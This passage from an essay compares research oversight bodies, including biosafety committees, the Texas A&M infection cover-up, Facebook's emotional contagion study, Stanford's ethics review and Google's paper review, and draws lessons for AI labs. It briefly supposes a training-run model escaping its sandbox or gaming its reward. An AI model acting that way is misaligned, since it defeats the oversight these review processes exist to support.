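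NIH did little to find such cases. An official told Field that the agency's relationship with the committees was largely based on trust. NIH did not collect the committees' minutes, and in about 30 years it had cut off funds only once. In 2022 another official, Jessica Tucker, told Undark that NIH still did not audit committees because "that isn't really our role as a funder".

### Staff, time and expertise

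Biosafety committees have less staff support than the committees that review research on people and animals. Johnson and Dobos (2019) surveyed institutions across the country for *The Evolving Landscape of Institutional Biosafety Committees and Biosafety Programs*. They found that 57 percent of responding institutions had at least one full-time employee supporting the biosafety committee, compared with 86 percent for animal research committees and 85 percent for human research committees. Most respondents also said their biosafety committee reviewed hazards beyond those NIH required. Some of the staffing gap may reflect lighter workloads, since a small college may have few biosafety projects, and staff numbers don't measure the quality of reviews.

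Understaffing can at least slow reviews. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* examined 807 projects submitted to human research committees at several universities. Paperwork took longer where each employee handled more projects, and full reviews took a median of 57 days at the three slowest committees, against 28.5 days at the other 12. Biosafety committees follow different rules, so these times are only a rough guide, but they suggest that researchers at the same university can wait twice as long depending on which committee reviews their project.

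The reviewers' independence matters too. Zach Adelman, an insect geneticist, joined the committee at Virginia Tech in 2007. NIH soon found that the committee was not working properly and made it review all the relevant research on campus again. Adelman later became chair. He read applications of 50 to 100 pages, assigned each to members who knew the subject, and sent some to outside experts when nobody at Virginia Tech did. He also had to tell senior scientists that their plans were not good enough while he was seeking tenure, which required senior colleagues' approval. The experience convinced him that committees can work if they have a committed chair and strong support from the university. An AI lab would put junior researchers in the same position if it asked them to review projects led by people who decide on their promotions.

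Undark's reporter watched three committees at work in New York and saw brisk, specific discussions. At Columbia University, a community member with experience in clinical research asked whether a laboratory that wanted to study both SARS and MERS viruses had done enough to keep them apart. Outside members are supposed to ask this kind of question, though most neighbors would not have this member's research background.

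Even an active committee can apply the wrong rule. Hammond told Congress that the University of Wisconsin's committee approved work at biosafety level 3 with complete genetic copies of the Ebola virus, although NIH required level 4. NIH, which was funding the research, did not notice the error.

Many companies and clinics now hire a committee instead of forming one. By 2022, three firms ran more than 1,000 of these committees. One of the firms, Advarra, aimed to finish reviews within six business days and used a core group of experts who sat on hundreds of committees. These experts see far more projects than a university professor does and may judge them more consistently. Critics worried that a firm known for saying no would lose customers. Advarra's Daniel Eisenman replied that rubber-stamping would ruin its reputation. The firm does have something to lose, but a careless approval may never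 come to light, while a customer notices a refusal immediately.

### Texas A&M's unreported infection

On February 9, 2006, a laboratory worker at Texas A&M University caught *Brucella*, a bacterium that causes a serious fever, from a chamber used to spread it through the air. *High-Containment Biosafety Laboratories* (2007), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programs for Congress, describes the case. The worker had a doctorate and long experience with tuberculosis, which people usually catch by breathing it in. She wore a respirator, but her glasses did not fit tightly, and investigators concluded that the bacteria entered through her eyes. Nobody had trained her to work with *Brucella*, and she had no federal permission to handle it.

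Inspectors from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) visited 13 days later and could not have known what had happened. When she fell ill, her doctor first diagnosed flu. A state laboratory confirmed the infection in mid-April, after she remembered the experiment.

*Brucella* was a select agent, one of the microbes and toxins that the federal government regulates most strictly because terrorists might use them. The university therefore had to report the infection to the CDC immediately. It waited a year, until Hammond asked for its records. In November 2006, GAO investigators had asked university officials whether any worker had been exposed to a select agent. None of the key officials who knew about the case mentioned it, though all of them were present.

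The CDC inspected Texas A&M in April 2007 and stopped its work with *Brucella*. On June 30 it extended the order to all select agents (AVMA, *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M*, 2007). The suspension affected five laboratories and 120 employees, and it was the first time the CDC had halted all such research at a site while waiting to inspect it (Campus Safety, *CDC Temporarily Halts Bioterrorism Research at Texas A&M*, 2007). Inspectors then found missing vials, experiments the CDC had never approved and at least seven cases in which unapproved people had access to select agents (CIDRAP, *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab*, 2007).

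In February 2008, with the suspension still in force, the university agreed to pay a $1 million fine. CIDRAP's *Texas A&M fined $1 million for lab safety lapses* (2008) reported that it was the largest yet for such violations. Officials counted more than a dozen violations and could have sought $500,000 for each, or over $6 million in total. Hammond thought bad publicity was a stronger deterrent than the money.

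A committee that approves a written plan cannot see who enters the laboratory months later. Checking this is largely the biosafety officer's job. At Texas A&M, the officer was an industrial hygienist with no biosafety training who took the role when his predecessor retired. An AI lab could have the same gap if it reviewed a training run carefully at the start and then left the monitoring to someone who did not understand the model.

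Texas A&M also defined accidents narrowly. Blood tests suggested that several workers had been exposed to the bacterium that causes Q fever. The university argued that they might have been exposed elsewhere, and told the CDC that it would count an exposure only once someone had symptoms. About half of Q fever infections cause no symptoms, so this definition would have excluded them.

Fear of punishment can make reporting worse. GAO noted that research institutions may stay silent to avoid bad publicity or the loss of grants, and it pointed to aviation, where investigators learn from mistakes without blaming individuals. The Texas A&M case, however, may have improved reporting at other universities. Hammond asked two others in Texas for their accident records, and every report of a select-agent accident they gave him dated from after the story broke. They had probably not been recording accidents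 before then, though it is possible that none had happened.

### Boston University's hybrid coronavirus

In October 2022 scientists at Boston University posted a paper on why the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus was relatively mild. They had put omicron's spike, the protein the virus uses to enter cells, on an early version of the virus. Live Science's *Lab-made COVID-19 hybrid sparks controversy* reported that the hybrid killed 80 percent of infected mice, while omicron killed none and the early version killed all of them. Newspapers compared the hybrid with omicron and reported that the scientists had made the virus more lethal. The university called this false because the hybrid was less lethal than the early version. Deaths in mice also could not show how the hybrid would behave in people, many of whom had some immunity to the early version but less to omicron's spike.

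Branswell (2022) reported in *BU lab wasn't required to clear potentially controversial study with NIH* that Boston University's biosafety committee and the Boston Public Health Commission had both approved the work. Boston requires city approval for all research at biosafety levels 3 and 4. The university also already posted its committee's minutes online, which was unusual.

The dispute was about whether the federal government should have known about the experiments. A framework called P3CO required federal review of government-funded projects that might create a more dangerous pandemic virus. Emily Erbelding of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, part of NIH, said her agency would have wanted to discuss the experiments in advance, according to The Hill's *NIH looking into Boston University's COVID-19 research*. Boston University replied that it had paid for the experiments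 itself.

However, the paper acknowledged five NIH grants. Lauer (2022), in *Preprint with Dr. Mohsan Saeed as corresponding author*, asked the university on behalf of NIH how the grants related to the work. Waters (2022), the university's head of research, answered that two had paid for shared instruments that the scientists used. The other three had supported tools used in the experiments, including a system for generating variants of the virus, but she argued that the experiments fell outside those grants.

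The hybrid would have been just as dangerous whoever paid for it. A rule based on funding is easy to check but a poor guide to risk, and it gives scientists a reason to pay for their most controversial work from another budget. An AI lab would make a similar mistake if it reviewed only training runs intended for products.

NIH money would not necessarily have led to a federal review. CBS News reported that scientists at the Food and Drug Administration had made similar hybrids that summer, and that the agency's internal committees decided the work did not qualify for federal review. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense specialist, told Zimmer and Mueller (2022) that the government should be giving scientists guidance on such questions.

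Local approval could not fully replace federal P3CO review, because a biosafety committee mainly decides how to contain an experiment. P3CO reviewers also considered whether the likely benefits justified the risk and whether a safer experiment could answer the same question.

### What strict rules cost

The best-known estimate of how much biosafety rules hinder research concerns select agents. After the anthrax letters of 2001, Congress tightened the rules for working with these agents. Laboratories must register with the government, meet detailed security standards and account for their stocks, and their staff must pass background checks. These rules have the force of law and are much stricter than review by a biosafety committee. Where they don't apply, a committee can approve a plan and let the scientists proceed.

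In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act on select agent research in the United States*, Dias and colleagues (2010) compared papers on anthrax bacteria and the Ebola virus from before and after 2002. They used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that is not a select agent, as a control. Funding per paper on the two select agents rose to about two to five times its earlier level. Authors also left the field at a higher rate, which did not happen with the control.

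The field kept growing under the rules. After 2002, the number of papers and authors rose and more institutions worked together, but funding rose much faster because the government was spending heavily on defense against biological attack. New laboratories have to hire and train people before they can publish, and some of the money may have gone into vaccines or equipment instead of papers. Even without new rules, such a sudden increase in funding would probably have produced fewer papers per dollar. Since the rules and the money arrived together, the study can't separate their effects, and it is weak evidence about the much lighter burden of an ordinary committee.

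The history of P3CO is a clearer example of delay. NIH's scientific reviewers approved two projects on bird flu viruses in 2013. The government paused funding for certain virus experiments in October 2014, and the scientists spent the money on other research. Federal reviewers later found both projects acceptable with some changes, and NIH released funds in 2019, according to *Research Reviews*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies. The scientists waited more than four years for permission, although the changes may have made the work safer.

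P3CO reviewers examined only two other projects while the framework was in force, and rejected the dangerous parts of both. Few scientists ever faced this review, since it covered just four projects in all. The small number could also mean that the officials who chose projects for review missed some, as critics of the Boston experiments suspected.

Kate Mellouk, who managed research compliance at Boston University, told Undark that Boston's extra layer of local review sometimes frustrated scientists and did not necessarily make anyone safer. The city disagreed and said its inspections gave residents assurance that federal oversight could not provide.

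### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

Getting minutes remained difficult long after Hammond's survey. In the fall of 2021, Undark asked eight institutions in the New York area for theirs, and six weeks later none had sent any. The June 2025 posting rule requires institutions to put minutes online as soon as the committee approves them and keep them there for at least five years. NIH says institutions may not black out facts that are already public, such as the names of the scientists and the organisms they use.

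Minutes can show how closely members read an application. U.S. Right to Know (2021) published minutes of an August 2016 meeting at which a university committee asked a scientist to explain the term "sealed trucks", because a reader might think the trucks were airtight. The committee also asked for a description of how the laboratory would contain tissue samples while moving them between buildings. Both requests were sensible, but they don't show whether a sample would otherwise have leaked. More usefully, posted minutes now let anyone compare how different committees treat similar experiments.

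In August 2026, NIH proposed a policy for all biohazards that would go further and replace the NIH Guidelines. Each institution would have to give NIH a written assurance that it will comply, and NIH would have to approve the assurance every four years (NIH, 2026). Human research committees already had to certify their compliance in 2005, when biosafety committees did not. NIH also drafted standard forms for minutes and accident reports, which would make both easier to compare. The comment period ended on October 19.

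Reviewing more hazards will add work for committees that are already short of staff, unless NIH removes enough low-risk projects from review to offset it. *Repositioning Biosafety From a Compliance Burden to National Strategic Infrastructure* (2026), a white paper based on surveys and interviews, describes biosafety practice in the United States as uneven and highly dependent on each institution's resources. ABSA International (2026), the association of biosafety professionals, asked NIH to set expectations for funding and authority like those for other research committees.

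A separate reform covers the most dangerous experiments. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order on the safety of biological research, and the policy it called for appeared on July 28, 2026. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) announced that the government will no longer fund "dangerous gain-of-function research", which makes a disease agent more harmful in ways that could seriously damage society. According to CITI Program, which trains researchers in compliance, scientists and their institutions must assess the risks and benefits of any experiment that might fall into this category, and a single independent body for the whole government then reviews it.

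The new policy gives the final judgment to an independent body, rather than to the institution that wants to do the research or the agency that wants to fund it. This answers an old complaint by critics such as the molecular biologist Richard Ebright, who told Undark that institutions had a built-in conflict of interest when they judged their own projects. But the independent body will see only the projects that scientists and institutions recognize as possibly dangerous. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reported that even some supporters of tighter rules fear the wording is too vague for them to recognize such projects. The executive order also leaves research without federal funding to a separate strategy, so the new policy does not settle the question that Boston University's experiments raised.

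### Accidents that nobody counts

Records of laboratory accidents are poor, and even with good records it would be hard to estimate how many accidents committees have prevented. Only a few countries require laboratories to report infections among their staff, according to *The Biosafety Research Road Map*. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) looked for accidents in which a laboratory used a disease agent as if it were harmless after failing to inactivate it completely. GAO could not establish how many had occurred in the United States between 2003 and 2015.

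Comparing accident reports between institutions would not reliably show which committees perform better, because a good committee may encourage people to report more. Texas A&M, for example, would have looked safer in 2006, when it was hiding an infection, than in 2007, when it began to report accidents properly.

A better test would be to send many committees the same set of applications, some safe and others with a deliberate flaw, such as a containment level too low for the virus. The results would show how often each committee approved flawed applications and how often it refused or delayed safe ones. This would not test what happens in the laboratory after approval. An AI lab could use the same method to check its own reviewers before relying on them to review a real experiment.

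## Research review at Facebook, Microsoft and Stanford

Most computing research is never reviewed by a committee that can stop it, as a biosafety committee can. American universities have institutional review boards (IRBs), which approve research on people before it begins. But under federal rules an IRB should not consider the long-range effects of applying what researchers learn. Many IRBs also decline to review AI projects that study an algorithm instead of human behavior, as Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues explained in *ESR* (2021). Companies that pay for their own research usually don't need an IRB. Facebook, Microsoft and Stanford University each built a review process to fill part of this gap.

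Even AI researchers who study people often do not mention any ethical review in their papers. In *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to read the papers from two large AI conferences. About 9 percent of the papers drew on new data from human participants, and only a quarter of those reported an independent ethical review (54 percent at one conference and 10 percent at the other). Some researchers may have had a review without reporting it, but psychologists routinely report theirs.

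### The emotional contagion experiment

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the News Feed, its main page of friends' posts, for 689,003 users. Adam Kramer of Facebook had designed the experiment with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University to find out whether emotions spread through written posts alone. Software classed a post as positive or negative if it contained at least one positive or negative word. It then hid some positive posts from one group of users and some negative posts from another. Each such post had a 10 to 90 percent chance of being hidden, depending on the user. Two control groups had a similar share of posts hidden at random.

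People who saw fewer positive posts used slightly fewer positive words, by 0.1 percentage points, and more negative ones, by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so the largest effect amounts to one positive word fewer every five weeks. Kramer and his colleagues argued that even tiny effects matter when a company has so many users, but they only counted words and did not measure how anyone felt.

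The paper appeared in June 2014 and caused an outcry. According to Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion*, critics objected mainly that users had agreed only to Facebook's standard terms of service and that no outside body had properly reviewed the ethics of the study. Two of the experiment's three designers were at Cornell, but Cornell's IRB had decided that the project fell outside its authority because Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma (2014), accepted that Facebook had no duty to follow the federal rules on human research, but was concerned that the company might not have fully respected the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. In July, a letter from the University of Maryland Carey School of Law (2014) urged the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer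 protection law, to investigate.

Facebook had a respectable reason to do the research. In *Research at Facebook*, its chief technology officer, Schroepfer, wrote that earlier studies had suggested friends' positive posts made people feel bad, and the company wanted to know whether this was true. The experiment suggested the opposite. If reviewers had forbidden the topic, Facebook would have known less about whether its product was harming people. But Schroepfer conceded that the company should have considered methods other than an experiment, and a wider and more senior group should have reviewed the plan. Such a group could have let Facebook study the question in a less objectionable way.

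### Facebook's review process

In October 2014 Facebook announced extra review for research on particular groups of people or deeply personal subjects, such as emotions, and for collaborations with academics. The contagion experiment would have qualified both because it studied emotions and because it involved academics. The rules covered internal work as well as research that Facebook might publish, so a scientist could not avoid review by keeping the results private.

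By 2016 Facebook required a manager to review every research project, as Jackman described in *Research review at Facebook* (2016). Researchers first attended a training course on the review process. They then proposed each project to a research lead, an expert in their field with training in research ethics. The lead could quickly approve routine product tests, such as changing a button's color, but sent sensitive proposals to a group of five experts in research, ethics, law and policy. This group often consulted other specialists, some from outside the company. Work could begin only when the whole group agreed that the benefits were clear and the researchers had addressed the risks.

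Requiring all five members to agree is a strict rule. If each member independently missed 40 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly objected to 5 percent of safe ones, all five would miss only about 1 percent of dangerous projects, but at least one would object to about 23 percent of safe ones. Members who discuss a proposal influence one another, so a real group would probably catch fewer dangerous projects and hold up fewer safe ones.

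The group could review only what the research leads sent it. Kramer and his colleagues had described their experiment as one of the many tests Facebook runs on how it ranks posts. A lead who looked only at the software change might have treated it like a new button color, so it made sense for Facebook to sort projects by subject. Jackman wrote that the company preferred to send the group too many proposals rather than too few. But she did not say how many the group received or refused, so outsiders cannot estimate either kind of error.

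Critics also doubted that the reviewers were independent. All five were Facebook employees, and the company declined to identify them, according to Benton's *Facebook Offers Details on How It Handles Research* (2016). Rey Junco, a professor at Iowa State University, argued that the board needed a member "who can't get fired", as MIT Technology Review's *Facebook's Rules for Experimenting on You* reported. DuPont's dismissal of Wilhelm Hueper is a good reason to take Junco's point seriously. Junco also wanted Facebook to put more emphasis on consent. The new process still let the company infer consent from a user's decision to sign up.

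More review would not necessarily have been better. A comment published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2014) pointed out that ethics committees wrongly approve some studies and wrongly reject others, and raised the question of whether Facebook's lawyers and policy staff had any training in research ethics. The outcry may also have made companies more secretive. According to Bit by Bit, some observers think that companies continued to run such experiments but stopped talking about them. This is hard to check, but companies do have an incentive to stay quiet, because Facebook attracted the criticism by publishing its results.

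### Microsoft's ethics review program

Microsoft Research set up its Ethics Review Program in 2013, before the Facebook controversy. The program offers guidance, education and reviews to Microsoft teams that do academic research with people or their data. In a talk on the program's early work, Janice Tsai described how she and her colleagues built an ethics framework and a system for submitting projects, and adapted both to the needs of researchers who study the web (Tsai (2015), in *Disrupting IRB*). Since 2017 Microsoft has also had an IRB registered with the federal government. Registration puts a board on an official list but does not certify the quality of its decisions.

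Researchers can think through some problems before they approach a reviewer. Microsoft Research's *Dataset Reflection Questions* (2025) is a questionnaire meant to help scientists who plan to use a dataset decide how to do the research and how to explain the limits of their findings. The instructions include consulting the IRB, so completing the questionnaire doesn't replace review. Self-assessment takes almost none of reviewers' time, but it works only for people who recognize a problem when they are asked about it.

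Microsoft's program also considers a study's effects on communities and societies, not only on its participants. Bernstein and colleagues, who drew on the program when they designed Stanford's review, wrote that this broader scope means far more projects need review. The program is still an imperfect model for an AI lab because it focuses on people and their data. A training run that teaches a model to write code may involve no human participants, but the model could still break out of its sandbox.

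### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review (ESR) began in about 2020. An AI institute at the university would not release grant money until researchers had completed the review, which gave the ESR a power that most ethics advisers lack. In their grant applications, researchers had to describe the risks to society, to groups within it and to the wider world. They also had to name principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design followed them. The ESR added this second requirement after early applicants listed possible problems and then argued that these were unlikely.

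The institute first used scientific merit to choose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two professors read each one, including one from a field close to the project and one with a different perspective. They rated their concern from 1 to 5 and wrote comments, and the panel met to discuss the most worrying cases. It either cleared a project or asked the researchers to respond. The panel kept the first comments anonymous and had its chairs handle later exchanges, to avoid damaging relations between colleagues. Zach Adelman did not have this protection when he chaired Virginia Tech's biosafety committee.

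One team wanted to build AI tutors for schools. The panel asked how the tutors would help teachers instead of replacing them, and which students would be represented in the data. It also worried that an AI system rewarded for keeping students engaged might concentrate on those least likely to drop out. The team agreed to design the system for classrooms with a teacher present, test it with diverse groups and work with experts in educational equity. A safety reviewer could similarly ask, for any reinforcement learning run, how the model could most easily earn its reward.

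The panel got a weaker commitment from a team developing sensors to detect stress at work. An oppressive employer could use such sensors to monitor staff, but the researchers' first response dealt only with how they would protect their own data. After further discussion, they promised to explain in every paper why the system's privacy features matter. This might influence other scientists, but it would not stop an employer who wanted to spy on workers.

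In its first year, the ESR reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller ones. It asked all six teams seeking large grants and ten of those seeking smaller ones to respond to its concerns. It eventually supported every project, although at least one panelist had wanted to veto several. The table shows the issues that came up most often in the 35 proposals for smaller grants.

| Issue | Proposals where researchers raised it | Proposals where the panel raised it |
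|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data, participants or users | 18 | 6 |
| Matters for an IRB, such as consent and data security | 14 | 6 |
| Failure to involve the people affected | 13 | 8 |
| Misuse by others | 10 | 8 |
| Harm to society as a whole | 10 | 5 |
| Harm to particular groups | 7 | 11 |

The panel was most useful for raising issues that researchers had overlooked. It raised harm to particular groups more often than any other issue, while researchers mentioned that harm least of the six issues. Panelists found at least one new issue in 26 of the 35 proposals. These counts come from the written record, so they do not depend on anyone's memory or politeness, but they do not measure how serious the new issues were.

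### How much the Stanford figures prove

The best-known result is that 58 percent of respondents said the review had influenced the design of their project. The survey went to the leaders of the 35 smaller projects, and researchers from 23 replied, so the figure represents about 13 people. With so few answers, the true share among similar researchers could easily be anywhere from 40 to 80 percent. If the review had no influence on the 12 projects whose researchers did not reply, the share across all 35 would be below 40 percent.

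In interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a concrete change resulting from the review. One of them, an engineer, was rethinking a project on buildings to put privacy first. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to affect their work later, and five saw no effect. The remaining researcher said the panel's advice might have changed the project, but it concerned data that the team had already collected.

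All the respondents were willing to submit to the ESR again, though 37 percent of those whom the panel had not asked to respond would do so only if required. Everyone who had gone through further rounds would do it voluntarily, which is more impressive because the review had taken more of their time. Even so, when 23 people all say yes, as many as one in eight similar researchers could be unwilling.

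Bernstein and colleagues acknowledged other weaknesses. They had not measured researchers' attitudes before the review, and a few researchers had applied for the grants partly because of it. The team that ran the ESR also evaluated it, although people outside the panel's faculty conducted the interviews. Respondents might have wanted to stay on good terms with a program that funded them. A change in a project's design also does not prove that the project became less harmful.

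The researchers had less reason to invent complaints, so their complaints are informative. Several could not tell how serious the panel thought a problem was. The panel scored this from 1 to 5 but did not share the scores with them. One engineer called the last round of questions "busy work" because it was not going to change the design. Scientists made a similar complaint to Bailyn about sign-offs. Another researcher was pleased that the panel dropped a question about sea levels once the team explained why it did not apply.

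Most respondents thought the ESR should be able to reject proposals, but some interviewees, mainly engineers, were wary. They feared that reviewers would block important research because of harms that might never happen. A medical researcher doubted that the panel should have much authority when it would face no consequences for approving a harmful project. Reviewers who are blamed for accidents, however, can protect themselves by refusing too much.

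Bernstein and colleagues argued that the ESR did not threaten academic freedom because researchers could look for funding elsewhere. Scientists in a company usually can't. An AI lab could similarly require review before allocating computing power, but a researcher who failed to get approval would have no other source, so she would need a better way to appeal.

### Algorithm review boards in other organizations

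Some organizations have boards that review the algorithms they build or use. For *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024) interviewed 17 people who worked with AI or data science. Eight of them worked at organizations with such a board: four in health, two in finance, one in technology and one in government. Five of the boards, not including the technology company's, could decide whether work went ahead.

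Ten of the 17 said review worked best as part of the organization's existing procedures, such as a bank's system for managing financial risk. Six mentioned support from leaders, and three of them thought it mattered most. Six also mentioned developers who were open to review, and an existing culture of regulation was another common answer. AI labs may find these conditions harder to meet than banks do, since they have less experience of regulation. But safety reviewers could use the procedures labs already have for security and for allocating computing power instead of creating a separate process.

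Money was the most common obstacle, mentioned by 13 interviewees. Seven said colleagues saw oversight as a loss because it slowed development. At one financial company, low-risk approvals could be almost instant and harder ones took two weeks to a month, while approval at one health organization could take more than a year. Some boards relied on volunteers, and one interviewee found it difficult to get timely reviews from people who put their main jobs first.

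These answers are opinions about what helps, and nobody compared successful boards with failed ones. That would be difficult because almost no one could say what success meant. Some boards counted reviews or approvals, and one financial company took the absence of public failures as a good sign. But failures can be hidden, as when Texas A&M concealed a laboratory infection. The sample was also small, and Hadley and colleagues chose technical staff, who may not have known everything their organizations did.

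Reviewers can also lose their jobs because companies measure their work poorly. One interviewee said that people who worked on responsible AI were often among the first to be fired, because companies judged them by their code or efficiency. Neither measure captures the accidents that reviewers prevent.

### Why early advice costs less

Researchers can follow advice more easily before they have collected data or trained a model. The team building AI tutors could agree to test them with diverse students because it had not yet recruited any. The researcher whose data already existed could do little with the panel's comments. In Facebook's case, the journal's expression of concern came two and a half years after the experiment, too late to ask the users for consent.

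The formula for weighing false stops against missed hazards covers only stopping a project or letting it run, but reviewers can also advise a change to the design. Suppose a change takes *c* days of work and reduces the probability of danger from *p* to *q*. It is worth making if (*p* − *q*)*M* is greater than *c*, where *M* is the harm from a missed hazard, expressed in days of work. If *M* is 1,000 days and the change would cut the risk from 2 to 1 percent, it is worth up to ten days. A researcher might need two days to make the change while planning and 60 once the data are in, so the advice would be worth following at the start but not at the end, even though the danger is the same.

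Reviewers have fewer options once research is finished. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the wider effects of their research. Its ethics advisers examined 13 papers that had strong technical reviews but raised ethical concerns, according to *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021). The conference rejected four and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised their discussion of effects or removed problematic data. The research was already done by then, as it is when Google reviews a paper before publication.

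Researchers who are asked about risks early also need help answering. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscientists had to list the possible dangers of their projects when they applied for grants. Very few discussed effects on the environment, and most discussed only relatively minor matters such as laboratory safety. Some later said they had felt they lacked the expertise. Those who considered wider risks had involved specialists from other fields, as Stanford's panel did for every project.

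Early reviewers can judge only the plan, which may change. Bernstein and colleagues wanted funded researchers to report annually on whether their projects had changed in ways that called for another conversation. Annual reports would be far too infrequent for an AI training run, so a lab that adopted Stanford's early conversations would have to repeat them whenever tests showed that the model had gained a relevant new ability.

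## Publication review at Google and Google DeepMind

Google's review of its researchers' papers can stop a dangerous method or a trade secret from being published, but it comes too late to prevent harm from the research itself. Since 2020, Google has also used publication review to limit legal risk and protect its reputation. Researchers came to suspect that executives were shielding the company's products from criticism, and some of the best-known left.

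### The sensitive topics review

Google researchers needed internal approval to publish any paper. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces a December 2020 email in which Jeff Dean, then the head of research, told staff that reviewers required two weeks. Reviewers normally checked for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said reviewers had never judged the quality of his literature reviews, according to MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

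In June 2020 Google added a second check, the "sensitive topics" review. Reuters reporters Dave and Dastin described it that December, drawing on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews. Google asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing any of dozens of topics. The list included face analysis, sorting people by race, gender or political affiliation, and bias in Google's own services. It also included China, Iran, Israel, the oil industry, COVID-19, religion, insurance, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.

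Research on some of these topics can lead to direct harm. For example, a government could use face analysis to track its critics. Other topics, such as telecoms and the oil industry, seem sensitive more for business reasons. Google wrote on one of the internal pages that "seemingly inoffensive projects" were increasingly raising "ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues", and it put all four concerns under one rule from the start.

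Google asked for changes to at least three papers. One was about recommendation systems, which choose what people see on services such as YouTube. Shortly before publication, a senior manager told the authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they should not hide the real challenges. In the draft, the authors had warned that these systems can promote disinformation and unfair results and lead to political polarization. In the published version, they wrote that the systems can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. They also removed all references to Google products.

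In a paper on understanding foreign languages, the researchers softened a reference to Google Translate's mistakes. Another paper showed that AI models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page of a Harry Potter novel. After exchanging more than 100 emails with reviewers, the researchers cut a passage on how such leaks could break copyright and European privacy law, but they published the finding.

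The change to the third paper seems the easiest to defend. Readers still learned what the models could do, and Google had an obvious reason not to publish legal arguments that someone could use against it in court. The change to the paper on recommendation systems removed a warning about the technology itself.

Three papers are very few compared with the more than 1,000 projects that, by Dean's count, the research division had worked on in the past year, but far fewer of those projects would have criticized Google's products. The figure of three also excludes any researchers who avoided a listed topic to save trouble. Four staff researchers told Dave and Dastin that they believed Google was starting to interfere with crucial studies of harm. One of them, Margaret Mitchell, spoke of "a serious problem of censorship".

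### The dispute over the language-model paper

Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru, who was known for showing that facial recognition made more mistakes on women and people of color. In 2020 Gebru wrote a paper with Google colleagues and outside academics about large language models, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that these models used a great deal of energy, absorbed racist and sexist language from the internet, drew effort away from better approaches, and could fool people by sounding human. The subject mattered commercially because Google already used such a model in its search engine.

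Gebru said she had told the public relations and policy teams about the idea before she wrote the paper. If so, she had followed much of the sensitive topics procedure. She also sent the draft to more than 30 researchers for comments. She wrote that over two months the two teams asked her for updates but gave no feedback.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" was sent for formal approval on October 7 and approved a day later, according to Vice. Dean objected that reviewers had been given one day instead of two weeks, and that the paper had been submitted without waiting for their comments. But he acknowledged that someone had approved it. A letter from staff cited data showing that 41 percent of reviews came after the two-week deadline, so Google can't have enforced it strictly.

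In late November an executive, Megan Kacholia, called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her own name and those of several colleagues, Simonite (2021) reports in *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. Gebru recalled Kacholia saying that product leaders and others in the company had found the work unacceptable. Gebru had until the day after Thanksgiving to comply.

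Kacholia gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing the paper's supposed flaws and told him to read it to her but not send it. By Gebru's account, the document suggested no specific edits. It said that the paper treated its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems. Gebru sent back six pages asking how she could revise the paper. In her next email, Kacholia asked Gebru to confirm that she would withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names.

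Dean instead told staff in writing that a team from several parts of the company had reviewed the paper and found that it fell below Google's standard. In his view, it ignored recent work on making language models more efficient and less biased. MIT Technology Review obtained a draft, which had 128 references and mentioned several such efforts but argued that they were not enough. The linguist Emily Bender, an outside co-author, said she was open to adding more references. Missing references are easy to add, so Dean's reasons would better justify asking for revisions than ordering a withdrawal.

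On December 1, Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise, she wrote, she would leave once she had prepared her team. The same day, she emailed an internal list for women and their allies at Google Brain, the AI lab where she worked. She accused the company of silencing marginalized people and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because it made no difference.

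Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and ended Gebru's employment at once because, she said, parts of the email to the list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Google has always maintained that Gebru resigned, while Gebru says the company fired her. She had said she would leave if Google refused, but she had not offered to go immediately, so at least the timing was Google's decision.

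More than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people signed a letter of protest. Google's attempt to withdraw the paper made it far better known. AI researchers passed it around, and Simonite reports that many found it neither controversial nor particularly remarkable.

Google also fired Mitchell in February 2021. Sources inside the company said she had used a script to collect notes from her work email about alleged discrimination. Google said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies and taken confidential documents.

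### The promised questionnaire

That month, research executives told staff at a meeting how they planned to regain trust. Dean admitted that the sensitive topics review "is and was confusing" and said he had asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules, according to Fudzilla. The division's chief operating officer, Maggie Johnson, said teams were already trying out a questionnaire to assess a project's risk and help scientists through the reviews. She expected to introduce it by the end of June and said most papers would then need no extra vetting, according to Slashdot's *Google Pledges Changes To Research Oversight After Internal Revolt*.

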